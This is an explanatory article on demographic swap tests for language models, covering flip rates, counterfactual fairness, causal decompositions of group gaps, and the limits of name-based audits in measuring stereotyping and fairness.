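# Demographic swap tests for language models: what flip rates show about stereotyping and fairness

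## What a demographic swap test is and what its flip rate counts

A demographic swap test checks whether a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that writes text in reply to a prompt) answers differently depending on who the prompt is about. The tester takes a prompt about a person, changes only the words that indicate the person's gender, race, age or other group, and compares the two answers. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed a university application from a high-school senior with a grade average of 4.00, an SAT score of 1130, a computer science club and a lawn care business. When the pronouns were "he", the model rejected the applicant, and its reasoning described the SAT score as a "significant hurdle". When the pronouns were "she" and everything else was the same, the model did not reject the applicant.

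The original prompt and its swapped version make up a counterfactual pair, and a pair flips when the model's final answers to the two versions differ. One flip proves little. Testers therefore run hundreds or thousands of pairs and report the flip rate:

flip rate = number of pairs with different answers ÷ number of all pairs

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models 9,346 pairs of emergency-department cases and asked them to rate each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. Gemini-3-Flash assigned different levels to the two versions in 1,098 pairs, a flip rate of 11.7%. The flip rate counts only changes in the final answer, so a pair has not flipped if the model gives different explanations for the woman and the man but assigns both the same level.

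### Three ways to swap

The simplest swap states the group explicitly. In one set of cases in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a line at the top gave the patient's age, race and sex. The experimenters varied the race among four groups and the sex between man and woman.

Gender in running text takes more editing because many words mark it. The gender-swap instructions in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice, cover pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", nouns such as "mother" and "husband", and Reddit shorthand such as 28F, which becomes 28M. All other medical content must stay word for word. A missed pronoun leaves the patient a man in one sentence and a woman in the next. Some cases can't be sensibly swapped. Young and Matthews left 22 patients unpaired because their complaints, such as pregnancy and prostate trouble,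 occur in only one sex.

A name swap leaves the group unstated and relies on the model to infer it. In a second version of the pain cases the patient had only a name and an age. Whether a model picks up such a cue is an open question in each test. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, researchers showed four models nothing but job applicants' names and honorifics and asked for a guess at race or ethnicity. The models identified Arab names in 93.5% of answers and Black names in 45.8%. A low flip rate on a name swap could therefore mean that the model disregards race, or that it never registered race in the first place. (Names also carry hints of class and age, a long-standing complaint about experiments that use them.)

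Many tests combine these edits. Young and Matthews changed the gender word, the pronouns and the first name together in their main comparison. Two studies can therefore both report a flip rate for gender even though they changed quite different words.

### From employers to classifiers to language models

Social scientists used this design before language models existed. They sent employers résumés that matched in every relevant way except the name, and counted the replies. The best-known of these experiments, by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, compared names common among White Americans with names common among Black Americans. The pain-management audit follows this tradition in its choice of names.

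*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar idea to toxicity classifiers, which estimate how likely an internet comment is to be rude or abusive. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

Their name for the property that this classifier lacked is counterfactual token fairness, a token being a word or piece of text as the program reads it. Start from a list of identity words. For every comment x that contains one of them, form each version x′ in which another word from the list takes its place. A classifier f has counterfactual token fairness if, for every such pair,

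|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap in scores that the tester will accept. The name echoes the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues (2017), who defined it through a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about a person; Garg and colleagues change words in a text and make no attempt to change the person. Their condition also concerns scores, which makes it more sensitive than a count of flips. With the cut-off for "toxic" at 0.5, a comment that moves from 0.55 to 0.95 after a swap has not flipped, but it has plainly failed the test for any small ε.

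Garg and colleagues exempt pairs whose correct labels differ, which they call asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. They had no reliable way to find such pairs, so as a rough remedy they focused on comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic, where they expected fewer of them. Their error analysis gives some idea of the errors that ignoring the exemption can cause. A classifier they trained strongly towards equal scores missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught, 27 of which had an asymmetric counterpart. It caught only 20 that the ordinary one missed.

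Later work keeps versions of this condition. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022), which already uses the term "flips", requires both texts in a pair to have the same correct label. It also replaces word lists, which tend to produce stilted text, with a language model that rewrites the text. For example, a comment about Muslim women and headscarves became one about Jewish men and yarmulkes. At Meta, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, labelled each of about 2,500 prompt pairs by whether the group matters to a correct response, and trained for equal treatment only where it does not.

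The method is in regular use. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports a "Counterfactual Flip Rate" in an audit of 18 models on call-centre transcripts. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that generates the pairs automatically from 1,508 entries about common stereotypes. One pair consists of a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and the same question about straight men.

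The answers to a question like that are paragraphs, which are almost never identical, so CAFFE fails a pair when a measure of similarity between the answers falls below a threshold the tester sets. The resulting failure rate is not a flip rate, and it depends heavily on the measure. With the threshold at 0.9, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of 10,858 pairs on a measure based on word co-occurrence, but its failure rate never exceeded 6.3% on one based on the language model BERT. Parziale and colleagues adopted the measure that flagged the most pairs. They acknowledge that different answers can both be appropriate, and an honest answer about the lives of gay men probably should differ somewhat from one about straight men.

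### Flip rate and net shift

Suppose a model approves or refuses 100 loan applications, each written once about a woman and once about a man, and the decision differs between the two versions for 12 of them. The flip rate is 12%, regardless of whether the woman or the man was refused in those 12 pairs.

The net shift is the share of pairs that flip against one group minus the share that flip against the other. If the model refused the woman and approved the man in six of the 12 flipped pairs, and did the reverse in the other six, then women and men received the same number of approvals and the net shift is zero. If all 12 flips went against the woman, the net shift is 12 percentage points. The flip rate is 12% in both cases. Even when the net shift is zero, a word that should not have mattered changed the decision in 12 pairs.

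In general, let a be the number of pairs that flip against women, b the number that flip against men, and N the number of all pairs. Then

flip rate = (a + b) ÷ N

net shift against women = (a − b) ÷ N

Neither a nor b can be negative, so their difference (the net shift) can't exceed their sum (the flip rate) in either direction. For a yes-or-no decision, the net shift is also exactly the gap in approval rates between the two versions, because a pair with matching answers adds the same amount to both rates. So if a model flips on 2% of pairs, its approval rates for men and women on those prompts can't differ by more than 2 percentage points.

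The triage results give a sense of how far apart the two numbers can be. Among Gemini-3-Flash's 1,098 flips, Young and Matthews counted 1.34 that rated the woman as less urgent for every one that rated the man as less urgent. That works out at roughly 629 against 469, a net shift of about 1.7 points beside a flip rate of 11.7%. (On a five-level scale the net shift records only the direction of each flip. The average change in level could be larger if some flips jump several levels.)

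The ceiling applies only to the average over the prompts the tester chose. If every flip in a 2% total fell within one tenth of the prompts, the flip rate there would be 20%. The ceiling also applies only to the answers the tester recorded. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a model's probability of answering "yes" can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 after a swap without a flip, because "yes" is still the likelier answer. If that happened on every prompt, a tester who recorded only the likelier answer would report a flip rate of zero, but a system that sampled its answers from the same probabilities would say "yes" ten percentage points less often to one group.

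### What people conclude from flips

A stereotype is a generalisation about what the members of a group are like. In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that a model learned because it worked on the training data, even though it relies on a cue that has no bearing on the correct answer. The classifier that flagged "Some people are gay" had very likely learned a shortcut, because words like "gay" appeared relatively often in training comments that raters had marked as toxic. It could have learned that pattern without learning any generalisation about gay people. In a stereotype-driven shortcut, the model uses a generalisation about a group in place of evidence about the individual case. A loan model would be doing this if it rejected a woman with a high and steady income because women on average earn less.

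Researchers and journalists use flip rates to support three different claims: that a model is sensitive to the group label, that it stereotypes, and that it is unfair. Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Belief-Sim* that their flip rates measure sensitivity to demographic changes but "do not uniquely measure stereotype-driven shortcutting", and that low rates do not guarantee fairness.

Flip rates most directly support the claim that a model is sensitive to demographic changes. Even this claim needs a comparison, because models also change their answers after a harmless rewording or a rerun of the same prompt. Yang and colleagues provide such a comparison by testing whether a model reacts more to a demographic change than to other edits. They deliberately leave open whether the reaction is appropriate.

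To show stereotyping, a tester has to know something about why the answer changed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the university applicant, it may have relied on a generalisation about boys, or the application, with top grades and a weak SAT score, may have been so borderline that almost any edit would have changed the decision. The direction of the flips helps separate these explanations, because random flips should go both ways about equally often, and 12 out of 12 going against women is hard to attribute to chance. But even a consistent direction does not establish stereotyping, because the label may carry real information about the answer. Borah and colleagues asked models to predict whether a particular person would believe a given news claim. Groups differ in what they believe, so a model that changes its prediction with the person's age or education may be reflecting a real difference,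 though whether it should do so for an individual is a separate question.

Judging whether a model is unfair requires a standard for what the two people are owed, which a flip rate doesn't provide. A flip can be correct, as with the insult that works for only one group, and a model can treat everyone badly without any flips. Garg and colleagues tried a remedy they call blindness, which replaces every identity word on the list with the same placeholder, so that swapping one listed word for another cannot change the score. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" were then both scored as 61% likely to be toxic, though both are harmless. As they note, such a classifier may still discriminate through other words that tend to accompany the identity word, which a swap of the identity word leaves unchanged.

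## What changing a word can reveal about cause and effect

A swap test is an experiment in which only the group wording differs within a pair of prompts, so if answers change more often than they would on a rerun, the wording caused the extra changes. Researchers who study discrimination among people rarely get causal evidence this clean. But the test shows only the effect of a word in a prompt, while people who worry about discrimination usually care about how being a woman, or being Black, affects someone's chances. A woman's sex can affect the contents of her application years before she writes it, for instance through the jobs employers offered her and the time she spent looking after children.

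Causal graphs show such chains of influence. Each factor is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first factor may directly influence the second. A simple graph of hiring has an arrow from sex to work history, another from work history to the decision, and a third straight from sex to the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out that direct influence.

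Their running example is the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted male applicants at a rate 14 percentage points higher than female applicants. This gap could arise without anyone looking at an applicant's sex. Suppose that 50% of women and 70% of men apply to science departments, and that science departments admit 80% of their applicants while arts and humanities departments admit 10%. Then

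women admitted = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%

men admitted = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%

The gap is 14 points even though every department treats men and women alike. A tester who changed "Mr" to "Ms" on these applications would find no flips. These shares are one simple set of numbers that fits the gap, and the real university was more complicated.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that follows a change of group through the whole graph. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with all the consequences that this would have had for the person's file. In symbols, for someone in group a with file x:

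P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A stands for the group, X for everything else on file and Ŷ for the decision. U stands for background factors, such as a student's talent, that helped produce the file but that group membership does not influence. The left side is the probability of decision y for this person as she is. The right side is the probability of that decision if she were in group a′ with the same background factors. The two probabilities must be equal for every possible decision and every other group.

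Working out the right side takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the person's background factors from the file. For law students, Kusner and colleagues infer a hidden quantity they call knowledge from grades and entrance exam scores, after allowing for the effects of race and sex on both.
2. Change the group and keep the background factors as they are.
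3. Recompute everything downstream of the group. The grades and exam scores change first, and the decision follows from the new ones.

A tester who swaps names and pronouns carries out the second step and then goes straight to the decision. The grades, the jobs and the gaps between jobs stay as they were. What the test measures is therefore the direct effect of the wording and nothing further along the graph. Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments that randomise the names on job applications in a similar way, as changes to "race perception", which is one aspect of race among several. (Whether anyone can vary race or sex on its own is a separate argument.)

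### A model that never flips

Suppose a model shortlists every job applicant except those with a career gap of more than a year. 100 women and 100 men apply, and 40 of the women and 10 of the men have such a gap. The model doesn't use names or pronouns, so swapping them changes no decisions and the flip rate is zero. But the model shortlists 60% of the women and 90% of the men.

How many of the women would have fared differently as men depends on why they have gaps in their work histories. Suppose 30 of the 40 women with gaps have them because they are women. For example, they stopped work after having a child but would have carried on had they been fathers. The other 10 would have had gaps anyway, and the 60 women without gaps would still have none. Recomputing the work histories as if the applicants were men puts 30 more of them on the shortlist. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition,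 30% of the women would therefore fare differently, but a swap test detects none of them.

Strictly, the definition compares probabilities, because the model's developers often can't tell from a file which kind of gap it contains. If they can't tell the 40 women with gaps apart, each woman has no chance of being shortlisted but would have a 30 in 40 chance if she were a man. The model therefore violates the definition for all 40, including the 10 who would have had a gap even as men.

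The figure of 30 is also an assumption. It equals the difference between the women's 40 gaps and the men's 10, but those two counts don't establish it. Suppose these 100 women would have had 10 gaps if they had been men, as the actual men did. It could be that 30 women would lose their gaps and nobody would gain one. It could also be that all 40 would lose theirs and 10 of the other 60 would gain one, perhaps through military service. In the second case, 50 women would fare differently, but the employer would observe the same numbers.

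Kusner and colleagues ran a comparable test on data from 21,790 American law students. They trained one predictor of first-year grades without giving it race or sex, so swapping those attributes alone could not change its output. They then used a causal model to recompute the students' earlier grades and exam scores as if their race were different, and the predictions changed. The predictions barely changed when they did the same for sex, because sex had little effect on grades and scores in this data. These results depend on the causal model being true, which they assumed for the test. Their counterfactually fair predictors were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.92 or 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the predictor that left out race and sex.

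### A fair model that flips

A model can also be counterfactually fair and fail a swap test. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but for reasons unrelated to how they drive.

Put numbers on this in the simplest way. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red cars be X = A + U. Accident risk depends only on U, which the insurer can't see. An insurer that sets premiums by X alone overcharges the group. An insurer that uses X − A recovers U exactly and charges for aggressiveness alone. Now take a driver in the group with U = 2:

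| | Premium based on X | Premium based on X − A |
|---|---|---|
| Actual driver (A = 1, X = 3) | 3 | 2 |
| Swap test (A = 0, X still 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Full counterfactual (A = 0, X = 2) | 2 | 2 |

The formula that overcharges the group passes the swap test, and the fair formula fails it. Kusner and colleagues prove that, in linear models of this kind, a prediction fitted to X alone is not counterfactually fair, but one fitted to both X and A is. To be fair, the insurer needs to know the driver's race so it can correct for race's influence on the choice of car.

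A language model that flips is probably not making a correction this careful. But a model that gave applicants credit for overcoming obstacles would also flip, and that would not obviously be wrong. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, discusses such a case in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Two people apply to law school with the same score, but one has a disability that halves the time available for study. That applicant would presumably have scored at least as well without the disability, and the other would have scored no better with it. A predictor that rewards both the score a person would get with the disability and the score they would get without it will therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

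If a tester deletes the disability from the first application and leaves the score alone, the prediction may well fall. The edited application describes a different person, who reached the same score without the obstacle, rather than the same applicant without a disability. The same is true of many demographic swaps on a detailed résumé, wherever group membership helped determine what the résumé contains.

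### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim divide the gap between two groups into three parts. To write them down for hiring, let Y(w, m) be the decision when the application names a woman but the work history is the one the applicant would have had as a man. Y(m, m) and Y(w, w) are the decisions when label and history match. Then

direct effect = average of Y(w, m) − Y(m, m) among the men

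indirect effect = average of Y(w, w) − Y(w, m) among the men

spurious effect = average of Y(w, w) among the women − average of Y(w, w) among the men

Relabelling the men as women without changing their work histories, as a swap test does, gives the direct effect. Keeping the label and changing the histories to what they would have been if the men were women gives the indirect effect. The gap that remains after both changes is the spurious effect, which comes from differences between the two groups that sex did not cause. The three effects add up to the observed gap between women and men.

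In the career-gap example, the direct effect is zero. Suppose the men would have had as many career gaps as the women if they had been women. The indirect effect is then −30 points and accounts for the whole difference. Suppose instead that the women who applied were older than the men because the employer advertised to men and women in different places, and that older applicants have had more time to take a break. Changing these women's sex would not change their ages, and so their career gaps. None of them would fare differently as men, so the whole 30 points would be spurious. Each group's shortlisting rate is the same in both versions, and the flip rate is zero in both.

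Real gaps tend to combine direct, indirect and spurious effects. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) separated these effects in a large US health survey, comparing the diabetes rate among Black and Hispanic adults with the rate among White adults. The direct effect raised the minority rate by 5.7 percentage points. The indirect effect, through education, income, body weight and exercise, raised it by another 2.7. The spurious effect lowered it by 5.2, because the minority respondents were younger and younger people have less diabetes. The total gap was about 3 points, smaller than the direct effect alone.

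What counts as a direct effect depends on which factors are held fixed. Here, it includes every influence of race on diabetes that does not pass through the four factors Plečko listed, and a longer list could shrink it. A swap test changes the demographic term and holds the rest of the prompt fixed.

That also means that a swap isolates the direct effect only when the prompt supplies the rest of the person's circumstances. In Plečko's experiments on language models, the prompts instead gave a person's race, sex and age, and asked for a story that mentioned the person's education and income, and whether they smoked marijuana every month. A second language model then extracted these details from the story. Changing the race in such a prompt can also change the invented education and income, so the model writing the story carries out a version of the third step itself, using whatever associations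 it has learned.

Plečko tested ten open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) and compared each one's effects with those in survey data. In the drug-use survey, Black and Hispanic respondents smoked marijuana less than White respondents with the same education, income, sex and age, by 3.8 points (±1.8). In stories by Google's Gemma 3 27B, the direct effect was reversed, with 4.3 points more marijuana use (±2.9). This comparison is better evidence of a stereotype than a flip alone because it also measures how the stereotype differs from the survey data. It assumes that the causal graph is right and that people of all groups answered questions about drugs equally honestly. Across three surveys, the ten models reversed between 7% and 44% of the effects that disadvantaged the minority group or women in the real data, and exaggerated between 15% and 44% of them.

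### Two meanings of "spurious"

In Plečko and Bareinboim's usage, a spurious effect is an association between a group and an outcome that arises because something else influences both. For example, a wave of migration might make one ethnic group younger than another, and so healthier, even though ethnicity has no effect on health. The term describes how people and outcomes are related in the world.

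Machine-learning researchers often use "spurious" for a fault in a model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on some aspect of its input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. If changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" changes how positive a review seems to a classifier, the classifier has this fault. Their name for its absence is counterfactual invariance. Let Z be the feature that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z. The requirement is that the predictor, f, give every such version of the text the same output:

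f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, leaving aside cases that have probability zero. Veitch and colleagues treat this as equivalent to counterfactual fairness when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) call it slightly stronger in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*. It requires the two outputs themselves to be equal, and Kusner and colleagues require only equal probabilities.

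The two kinds of spuriousness often occur together, because a model can learn the second from the first. Veitch and colleagues imagine training a model to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, using only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews, while most romantic comedies do regardless of quality, horror films will have higher ratings in the training data, even though being a horror film didn't make any of them better. A model trained on this data will probably learn to predict higher ratings for horror films, so the predicted rating will rise if a tester edits a review to make it seem to be about a horror film.

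Changing the genre in the input caused the model's output to change. This is a causal effect inside the model, even though genre and quality were linked in the training data only by an accident of which films were included. A swap test can therefore show that a model relies on a group label, but not whether the label's link to the outcome in the world is causal, accidental or absent.

The swap test also doesn't show whether a model's reliance on the changed word is a fault. Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst, since using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion of it may be reasonable for some purposes. A group difference can also exist without any flips and be entirely spurious in Plečko and Bareinboim's sense, as when the women who apply for a job happen to be older.

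### Which routes are acceptable

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form forbids the group from influencing the decision, directly or indirectly. Many people will find that too strict. An employer may have good reason to prefer recent experience, and a university can hardly ignore which course someone has applied for. Kusner and colleagues therefore also describe a path-specific version, in which someone decides which paths through the graph are unfair. The decision must stay the same when the group changes along those paths only, while the person's circumstances along the other paths stay as they actually are.

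Kusner and colleagues apply this to Berkeley admissions. They judge the gap acceptable if it results from women choosing to apply to more competitive courses, and unfair only if sex directly affects admission. Plečko and Bareinboim draw the same arrow from sex to choice of department, but they explain it by "various societal pressures" that keep women out of science. Both accounts use the same graph and could use the same numbers, but someone who accepts the second explanation has much less reason to excuse the gap.

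US law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute such as race or sex in the decision, and Plečko and Bareinboim connect it with the direct effect. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than another, which an employer may defend as a business necessity. The employer in the career-gap example would pass a test for disparate treatment but might have to defend the rule against a claim of disparate impact. A flip rate of zero shows that the model is fair only if one accepts every indirect route to the decision, including the one from motherhood through a gap in the résumé.

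In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) describe software they built that lets a user choose which causal routes to keep. In their example, an analyst wants fictional job applicants for testing an employment service. The analyst supplies each applicant's sex and age, and wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that pass through education. The software adjusts a statistical model of census data accordingly, draws an education, job status and salary from it, and gives these to a language model to write up as a story.

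In tests with four language models, removing every effect left no statistically detectable gap between groups in any of 20 comparisons. When the user allowed the route through education, a salary gap remained, as it should. A swap test on that second setting would show an intended difference in average salary between male and female applicants. The approach needs population data and a credible causal graph. Okanović and colleagues let a language model propose the graph when none is available, and they warn that experts may have to correct it.

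### Does it all come down to equal rates?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that background factors and alternative lives, which are hard to observe, add little to demographic parity. Demographic parity requires that each group receive each decision at the same rate, which anyone with the records can check by counting.

Rosenblatt and Witter prove that counterfactual fairness and equal decision rates across groups imply each other. A counterfactually fair predictor relies on background factors, which are independent of group membership, so every group must get the same spread of decisions. For the other direction, they start with any predictor that has equal rates and define its output as the background factor. Changing a person's group leaves background factors unchanged by definition, so the output stays the same and the predictor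 counts as counterfactually fair. They also report that two simple methods of equalising rates beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, speed and the fairness criteria.

Silva objects mainly to the second proof, because calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything in a person's life. To illustrate this with the career-gap model, suppose a new set of applicants has 100 women and 100 men. Ten of the women have a gap, all because they are women, and 10 of the other women would have had one as men. If 10 of the men also have gaps, the model shortlists 90% of each sex and its decisions never flip, but 20 of the women would have fared differently as men. Kusner and colleagues had similarly pointed out that averages can be equal even when half the people are much worse off because of their group and the other half much better off.

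Silva's counterexample uses test scores. A predictor rates each person by how many standard deviations they score above or below their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, both groups have the same spread of ratings. A woman who scores two standard deviations above the average woman is rated 2. Her expected rating as a man would be 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores that people would get as women and as men. If ρ is 1, her rating would stay at 2 and the predictor is counterfactually fair to her, but if ρ is 0.5, her expected rating would drop to 1. No amount of data can reveal ρ, because nobody has both scores.

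Silva accepts the first proof for the simple case where the predictor uses only factors that are independent of the group. The proof fails when the predictor uses something that is correlated with the group but not caused by it. For example, a model that rejected applicants over 50 would be counterfactually fair with respect to sex, since changing a woman's sex does not change her age. But if the women who applied were older than the men, the model would still shortlist a smaller share of them. Veitch and colleagues likewise find that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates overall under some causal graphs and equal rates among people with the same true outcome under others. These two requirements are usually incompatible.

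Silva is right about the logic, and Rosenblatt and Witter concede part of the point. They cite a proof that a predictor with equal rates can fail counterfactual fairness once someone has fixed the causal model, and say that their own result is for an analyst who is free to build the model. But that freedom is a weakness. Kusner and colleagues admit that the assumptions behind a counterfactual are in general impossible to test fully, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. A company that picks its own causal model can therefore strongly influence the verdict. An auditor can count flips if given access to the model, and compare shortlisting rates if given access to the records. To find out whether 30 women or none lost their place because of their sex, the auditor would also need evidence about why women take career breaks.

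## What names and group labels carry besides the demographic attribute

Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé suggests a different race, but it also swaps a common name for a rarer one and may suggest a different religion, neighbourhood or family income. Changing "a cartoonist" to "a White cartoonist" states a race but also produces a phrase that hardly anyone writes. If a model's answer changes after such an edit, any of these differences could be the reason.

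### One edit, several changes

Epidemiologists have long dealt with a similar problem. In *Compound Treatments and Transportability of Causal Inference* (2011), Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele discuss treatments that people can carry out in several ways, such as preventing obesity. Someone might stay slim through exercise, a strict diet or heavy smoking, and these won't have the same effect on how long they live. The average effect of preventing obesity therefore depends on how many people use each method:

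average effect = p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + …

where p₁ is the share of people who use the first method, e₁ is that method's effect, and so on. Two towns can show quite different benefits even if each method works equally well in both.

The same formula applies to a swap test that marks race in more than one way. Suppose a model's loan approval rate falls by 1 percentage point when a line at the top of the prompt changes from "Race: White" to "Race: Black", and by 5 points when "Greg" becomes "Jamal". A tester who uses each edit in half the prompts will report a drop of 3 points, while one who changes the line at the top in nine prompts out of ten, and the name in the rest, will report 1.4 points for the same model. Each result is an average of the two effects, weighted by how often the tester chose to use each edit, so neither number is the effect of race.

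A tester can avoid this by reporting each edit separately. But most readers want to know how the model treats Black applicants in general, and they can't tell from the result for one line of text how the model will respond to another.

### Names as signals of race and class

Even two names that signal the same race can have different effects. For their 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 résumés, to which they assigned names at random. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Among the Black-sounding women's names, however, the rate was 2.2% for Aisha and 9.6% for Ebony. Emily got 7.9%, so an experiment that compared only Emily with Ebony would have suggested that employers preferred Black applicants. (Each name appeared on a couple of hundred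 résumés at most, so some of this spread is chance.)

Class is the most obvious other attribute a name may signal. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt (2004) found in California birth records that distinctively Black names were more common among children born into poorer circumstances. An employer who doesn't call back an applicant named Lakisha may be reacting to race, to a guess about her family's income, or to both. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by looking up the typical education level of mothers who chose each name. Within each race, they found little sign that names from less-educated mothers received fewer callbacks. This is some evidence against the class explanation, but the check had only nine names for each combination of race and sex.

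Choosing better names is difficult because people link race with social class. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked people which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to recognise a name as Black if it was typical of those given by less-educated Black mothers (such as DaShawn and Tanisha) than by highly educated Black mothers (such as Jalen and Nia). Testers who pick the names most reliably recognised as Black will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer background. If they avoid those names, more readers will fail to recognise the intended race.

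Language models are trained on text by people who associate names with more than a demographic group, so the models may well have learned those associations too. Testers can at least use many names per group, report the results name by name, and run a version that states the group without a name. Young and Matthews separated the effect of names from that of gender in their triage audit.

### Equal résumés and unequal uncertainty

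The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman (1993) raised a different problem, which remains even when names signal only the demographic attribute. A résumé shows only some of what an employer cares about. If the unseen part is equally good on average in two groups but varies more in one of them, a test with matched résumés can find a gap when the employer has no preference between the groups, or miss a preference that exists.

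To see how, let r be the quality shown on the résumé, c the standard that an applicant has to reach, and s the spread (standard deviation) of the unseen part, which averages zero and follows a bell curve. The chance that an applicant reaches the standard is

P = Φ((r − c) ÷ s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that s is 1 for group A and 2 for group B, and that employers invite applicants in proportion to this chance:

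| | Weak résumé (r − c = −1) | Strong résumé (r − c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Group B | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Group B, if employers deduct one point | 15.9% | 50.0% |

If employers deduct nothing for group membership, group B does better on weak résumés and worse on strong ones. An applicant with a weak résumé reaches the standard only if the unseen part is unusually good, and unusual values are more common in group B. An applicant with a strong résumé usually falls short only if the unseen part is unusually poor, which is also more common in group B. If employers do deduct a point from everyone in group B, an experiment that sends out only weak résumés will show equal treatment.

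*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (David Neumark, 2012) showed how to correct for this if the experiment includes résumés of varying quality. In the example, converting the percentages back into positions on the bell curve gives −1 and 1 for group A, and −1 and 0 for group B with the deduction. The same improvement in the résumé moved group A by two points and group B by one, so the unseen part must vary twice as much in group B. Doubling group B's positions gives −2 and 0, which are below group A's by one point in both columns, the size of the deduction. The method assumes that employers value the same qualification equally in both groups. When Neumark applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, he still found discrimination against Black applicants.

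A language model could behave like these employers if it has learned that a résumé is a less reliable guide for one group. A test using only weak applications could then show a net shift in one direction, and a test using only strong ones could show the opposite, so testers should vary the strength of the cases. The critique doesn't show that such a model is fair, though, because the model is still changing its answer based on the label and applying a generalisation about the group to an individual.

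### Can race or sex change on its own?

Some philosophers and legal scholars think it is a mistake to treat race, as this section has so far, as one ingredient among several that a careful enough tester could isolate. They object to a common idea of discrimination found in the US court decision Carson v. Bethlehem Steel. The court asked whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if "everything else had been the same". The computer scientist Judea Pearl cites this passage in support of a causal theory of discrimination, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes.

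The usual objection to this test is that nobody can change a person's race just before a job interview. Statisticians such as Paul Holland therefore argued that race can't count as a cause in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, considers this practical obstacle minor. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and discovers that a shop gives him his newspaper for free. Changing the name on a résumé similarly changes the race that other people perceive.

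Kohler-Hausmann's own objection concerns what race is. According to social constructivists, slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions turned certain physical features into signs of a social position, and to be Black or White in America is to have that position. Without this history, skin colour would be like freckles. A shopkeeper who overcharged people with freckles would be irrational or mean, but few would think society needed civil rights laws to stop it.

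On this view, it is hard to hold everything else the same, because a reader may interpret identical text differently depending on the applicant's race. Suppose a researcher lists a high-school diploma on the résumés of a Black and a White applicant. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may assume that the diplomas reflect different educations. The researcher could name the same well-known, mostly White school on both résumés, but then the employer may wonder how the Black applicant got in. Adding a test score doesn't help much either, because scores also depend on schooling. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a qualification.

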